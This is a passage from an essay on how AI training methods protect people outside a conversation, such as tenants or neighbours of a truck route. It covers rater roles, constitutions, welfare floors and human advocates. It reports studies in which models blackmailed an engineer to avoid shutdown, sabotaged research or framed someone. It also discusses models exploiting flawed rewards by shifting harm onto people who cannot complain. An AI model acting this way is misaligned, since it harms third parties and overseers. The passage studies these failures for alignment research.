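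Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that floors give power to whoever sets them, and do not say who should set them. They point out that ordinary RLHF already gives similar power to whoever selects the raters, because that selection determines how much each group counts. Floors make the decision easier to see and dispute.

Letting raters vote on the floors would not fully solve this, because a majority could set a minority's floor too low to have any effect. *Position: Alignment Needs Rule-Class Routing Before Preference Learning* argues that developers should classify rules before combining people's preferences, because a method of combining preferences cannot determine which questions it should be used to settle. On that view, some floors would have to come from outside the ratings, for example from law. The people who wrote those floors could still overlook someone, but they would be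 able to include people who had given no ratings.

Limiting the gap in a reward model's performance between groups does not guarantee either group a minimum, because the gap can close when the better-served group loses as well as when the worse-served group gains. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of limit, with penalties that grow during training while a gap is too wide. Choi and colleagues also note that removing the gaps completely is often impossible.

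Floors can also be impossible to meet. In the method of Wojtowicz and colleagues, a floor of zero is always achievable, because a model that tosses a coin meets it for everyone, but higher floors may conflict. For example, Ana could have a welfare of 8 or Ben could have 6, but they cannot both have at least 3, because the most that both can have is 2.4.

If Ana and Ben each had a floor of 3, both floors could not be met, and someone would have to decide how to relax them. Lowering both floors equally gives each person 2.4. Minimizing the total shortfall gives Ana 3 and Ben 2, so only Ben falls below his floor. Giving Ben priority gives him 3 and Ana 1.75. Mathematics alone cannot determine which option to use, and a developer who leaves the decision to the software is still choosing one.

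With the depot's present trucks, no split of 100 trips keeps the harm in both A and B below 30 units. The manager could raise the caps, but sometimes it is better to look for other options, such as running fewer trips or buying cleaner trucks.

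## Having others speak for people who cannot object

When a company trains a chatbot, it may protect people who never use it, such as a landlord's tenant. A rater may mark down a letter the chatbot drafts for the landlord because it treats the tenant unfairly, and the company may have a written rule against such letters. If these protections work, the argument's fifth premise is false, because the objective does penalize shifting harm onto people who cannot object. They sometimes seem to work. In ManagerBench, a few language models nearly always refused to harm people who had no say. But the rater has to notice the harm or the rule has to cover it, and the penalty has to outweigh what the system gains by causing it.

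### Three views of a rater's job

How well raters protect absent people depends partly on what a company hires them to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles.

In the first, *extension*, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, so a rater who disagrees with the designers counts as wrong. OpenAI's researchers, for example, wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, to "our preferences", and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

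Extension protects absent people only if the designers thought of them. If the designers forgot about tenants, a rater who marks down the landlord's letter for the tenant's sake has made a mistake by their standard, and may lose the job for repeating it. Hiring a wider range of raters would not help, because they would all be imitating the same designers.

In the second role, *evidence*, a rater's judgment gives the designers reason to believe something they might not have known. The judgment may concern a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or a community's views, such as whether people find a word offensive. To learn a community's views, a company needs a sample that resembles the community. For facts about harm, Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the idea that people's social position affects what they can know. Outsiders often cannot foresee how a decision will hurt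 someone, so the raters' range of experience matters more than their exact proportions.

Suppose 2% of people have been evicted, and only they would notice that a letter misstates a tenant's rights. A random panel of ten has an 18% chance of including at least one of them. A company would need 114 random raters for a 90% chance, so it would do better to recruit such a person deliberately. It would also have to avoid deciding by majority vote, which would discard that person's judgment. Coyne criticizes companies that choose raters for their different experiences of harm and then average the differences away.

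In the third role, *authority*, the raters' decisions bind the company because of who the raters are, whether or not the decisions are right. Coyne compares the raters to a small legislature. They can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population, and the company probably also has to agree to be bound. On this view, leaving tenants out is unfair even if the other raters would have judged exactly as tenants would. But a representative panel can still vote to burden a minority. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when the people who lose one vote have a chance of winning others, which people outside the pool don't have.

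Coyne recommends choosing the role to suit the question: extension for a chatbot's tone, evidence for medical doses and authority for political controversies. A landlord's letter raises a factual question about whether it will cost the tenant money, and a question about how hard a landlord may bargain, on which reasonable people may disagree. A company could ask these questions separately and choose different raters for each.

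Instructions are often much vaguer. InstructGPT's raters had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that this leaves open whether they should follow company policy, their own views or the community's. It also leaves open who should be safe from harm, so a rater could reasonably think only of the user.

Coyne also warns that a company may select raters who agree with it, then present them as independent experts or as representatives of the public. Responsibility for a harmful answer then appears to shift to the raters, although the company keeps most of the control. A tenant who did find out about the letter would have trouble working out whom to blame.

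### Written principles and AI feedback

Developers can also replace the human rater with a language model. In Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, a language model judges which of several answers fits them best, and the developers train on those judgments. Coyne reports that early studies found AI feedback about as good as or better than human feedback on benchmarks, and much cheaper. Developers could therefore apply a principle against harming people outside the conversation to far more answers than human raters could read.

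Like the models in ManagerBench, the judging model can respond only to harms that the text reveals. It also relies on its earlier training text to work out what a word like "harm" covers, so it may judge common and widely discussed harms well but overlook ones that few people have written about.

Whoever writes the principles decides whom they mention. In ordinary Constitutional AI the designers write them, so Coyne classifies that step as extension. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group, such as one chosen to represent the public, writes them instead. Such a group can make rules for people who could never belong to it. For example, adults can write a rule about children without anyone asking the children whether it is a good one.

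Published principles do mention third parties. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes the goal of preventing "serious harm to users or others". The word "others" covers the tenant, but a lost deposit may not count as serious. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that these opening goals are not direct instructions to the model. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that aim on their own initiative. They should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

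The tenant gives no instructions in that chain. There are good reasons for this, since a chatbot that took the tenant's side without being asked might refuse reasonable requests or reveal what the landlord told it in confidence. But the tenant therefore depends on how other people wrote the rules and how the model applies them.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) analyzes this with a framework from economics, in which an agent acts on behalf of one or more principals. LaCroix argues that the people a system affects can be principals, as its users and owners are, so a system that works almost perfectly may still be misaligned because it serves some principals at the expense of others. In predictive policing, LaCroix observes, the communities most affected have the least access to ways of correcting the model. A rule that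 protects "others" does not by itself give them that access.

### Whether the training carries over to new situations

No list of principles can describe every way of harming someone, so a model has to extend what it has learned to cases its developers never thought of. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic. Earlier research had found that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of additional training, then measured how often it resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The table gives the average over the three tests. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

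| Additional training | Tokens | Harmful conduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of these examples with reasons | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging for absent people. In those examples, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave careful advice. The examples never tempted the AI itself, but training on them changed what it did when it was tempted. How well this worked depended on the quality of the advice. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

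Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped, cutting the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% even though the stories did not focus on blackmail. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

However, that later training rewarded the model for being harmless, whereas a complaint signal can reward it for shifting harm onto people who cannot object. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a flawed reward when training encourages it. The depot's reward is flawed in this way. Their results show that a model can learn to treat people better in unfamiliar situations, but not that it would continue to do so if it were rewarded for treating them worse.

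The victims in these tests were also easy to notice. The scenario described the engineer and the secret that the model could use against him. In one of the sabotage tests, the model behaved much better when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name, so part of the good conduct depended on the model playing a particular character. The same model may behave worse when a company runs it under its own brand.

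When the researchers used the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF to choose which examples of resisting temptation to train on, the results were worse than when a language model checked only that the AI had resisted. They think the preference model was poor at judging proper conduct in such situations. This counts against the hope that a model of raters' judgments will extend them sensibly to cases the raters never saw.

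Training a model on cases close to the test also makes the test a weaker guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Opus 4.5. If a developer trained a chatbot on hundreds of disputes between landlords and tenants, its good behavior toward tenants would be weak evidence of how it treats a user's employees or children.

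Anthropic's own view was more pessimistic by December. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended, often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also says that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems. These claims are consistent with the May results, which show that some methods generalize much better than others. They suggest that developers should test for harm to third parties in each new use instead of assuming that a general principle will prevent it.

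The wording of the principles may matter more than their small role in training suggests. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a written specification before the usual training on examples of good behavior. Two models that then saw identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification they had read about. A researcher could use this method to test whether mentioning third parties helps. One copy of a model would train on documents about a specification that includes an instruction to count harm to people who cannot complain, and another on documents about the same specification without that sentence. Both would then do the truck-routing task, with a reward for fewer complaints. If both sent the same number of trucks through the quiet district, the sentence would have made no difference.

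### Advocates with a duty to speak

Raters and principles protect absent people in general, but some institutions give someone the job of speaking for a specific person or group. In US cases of child abuse or neglect, courts appoint a guardian ad litem, who looks into the case and tells the judge what would be best for the child. Many US states have a consumer advocate, a public office that argues for households when a utility asks to raise its prices. The Environmental Protection Agency offers grants to communities near Superfund sites so they can hire an independent expert to explain the contamination and the cleanup plans.

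A consumer advocate addresses the problem Olson described. In the flight path example, no household would pay for the lawsuit alone, but a public office funded by $2 from every household could bring the case. The households would not need to organize, or even know that the case existed.

People affected by AI systems seldom have anything similar. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers who influence AI systems without a direct agreement with them. The study describes activists who lack support, and well-meaning practitioners who act as brokers for people outside the project. It also argues that meaningful participation requires first being informed, then giving consent, and then being able to shape the result. The tenant in the landlord's dispute does not meet the first requirement, because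 nobody has told them that a chatbot wrote the letter. An advocate for such people would have to act without their instructions.

Some evidence suggests that outside voices make a difference. Ajmani and colleagues cite a study in which involving parents in the design of child-welfare algorithms gave a fuller picture of the algorithms' possible failings. The Long Beach bargain and the faster Superfund cleanups in politically active places also suggest this, but in those cases people spoke for themselves, and people who can do that need an advocate least. People can also be involved without being listened to. Ajmani and colleagues cite a review of projects in which researchers tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them.

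Comparing cases that had an advocate with cases that didn't can be badly misleading. For example, children might have a 70% chance of a good outcome in easy cases and 40% in hard ones, with an advocate adding 10 percentage points in either. If judges appoint advocates only in the hard cases, 50% of the children with an advocate will do well, compared with 70% of the others, and the advocates will seem to do harm. Grants to communities can instead seem more effective than they are, because the communities that apply are often already organized. Where there are too few advocates for everyone, a court or agency could assign them by lottery to get a fair comparison.

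An advocate also needs someone to persuade, such as a judge, who can weigh one good argument against a hundred bad ones. A program trained on complaints only counts them. At the depot, if B's residents never complain, an advocate would have to file more than 20 complaints a day to keep the trucks in A. That would protect the residents, which advocacy weighting could not do, but the number of complaints would depend on the advocate's budget as much as on the harm. If a trip did only 0.8 units of harm in B, B's residents made their usual 4 complaints and the advocate added 17, the trucks would stay in A even though that route was more harmful. An advocate would do more good by taking part earlier, when the depot decides what to measure and which harms to penalize.

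### When the advocate is wrong

People who speak for others may misunderstand what those people want. An advocate for district B might oppose the trucks when most residents would accept them in return for jobs at the depot, much as some Japanese towns welcomed a dam. Raters can make the same mistake, and adding more raters will not correct it if they all share it.

A rough estimate can still be much better than none. Suppose the depot measures harm in A directly and relies on an advocate's estimate for B. If a trip in B does 1.5 units of harm, the program makes the right choice as long as the estimate is above 1, so the advocate can miss up to a third of the harm. Counting B's harm as zero sends every truck there and adds 50 units to the total. If a trip in B does only 0.8 units, an advocate who overestimates the harm by more than a quarter keeps the trucks in A, which adds 20 units. The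 case for an advocate is therefore good when the unseen harm is probably large, and weaker when the advocate has a reason to exaggerate.

Members of a group also disagree with each other. Families beside the road in B may want the trucks gone, while depot workers want them to stay. An advocate who has to take one position will let some of them down, and will probably hear most from the residents who come to meetings, which again favors loud people over quiet ones. An advocate can reduce this problem by reporting how opinion divides or by visiting people who have not come forward, and a court can appoint separate advocates when interests clearly conflict. A company that wants a single number to train on may find divided testimony inconvenient, but it would learn less from a number that hides the division.

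People usually deal with a bad representative by correcting or removing them. Voters can remove a politician, and a child may be able to tell the judge that the guardian is mistaken. Animals and people not yet born can never do either. They also cannot be drawn by lot for a panel, so on Coyne's third view nobody has the kind of authority to decide for them that a representative panel has over the public.

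The evidence view still applies to those who cannot object, because others can check an advocate's factual claims. A hen cannot dismiss the charity that speaks for her, but a vet can count broken bones, and researchers can measure how hard she will push against a weighted door to reach a perch. Her own behavior can then show that the charity is wrong about what she wants. For future people, physical harms are easier to predict than wishes. An engineer can estimate when a waste container will leak, and nearly anyone who drinks the water will be worse off. An advocate for future people therefore has a stronger case for preventing the leak than for preserving a forest. It is much harder to say whether people in 200 years would rather have the forest or the money from cutting it down, partly because what they want will depend on the world they grow up in.
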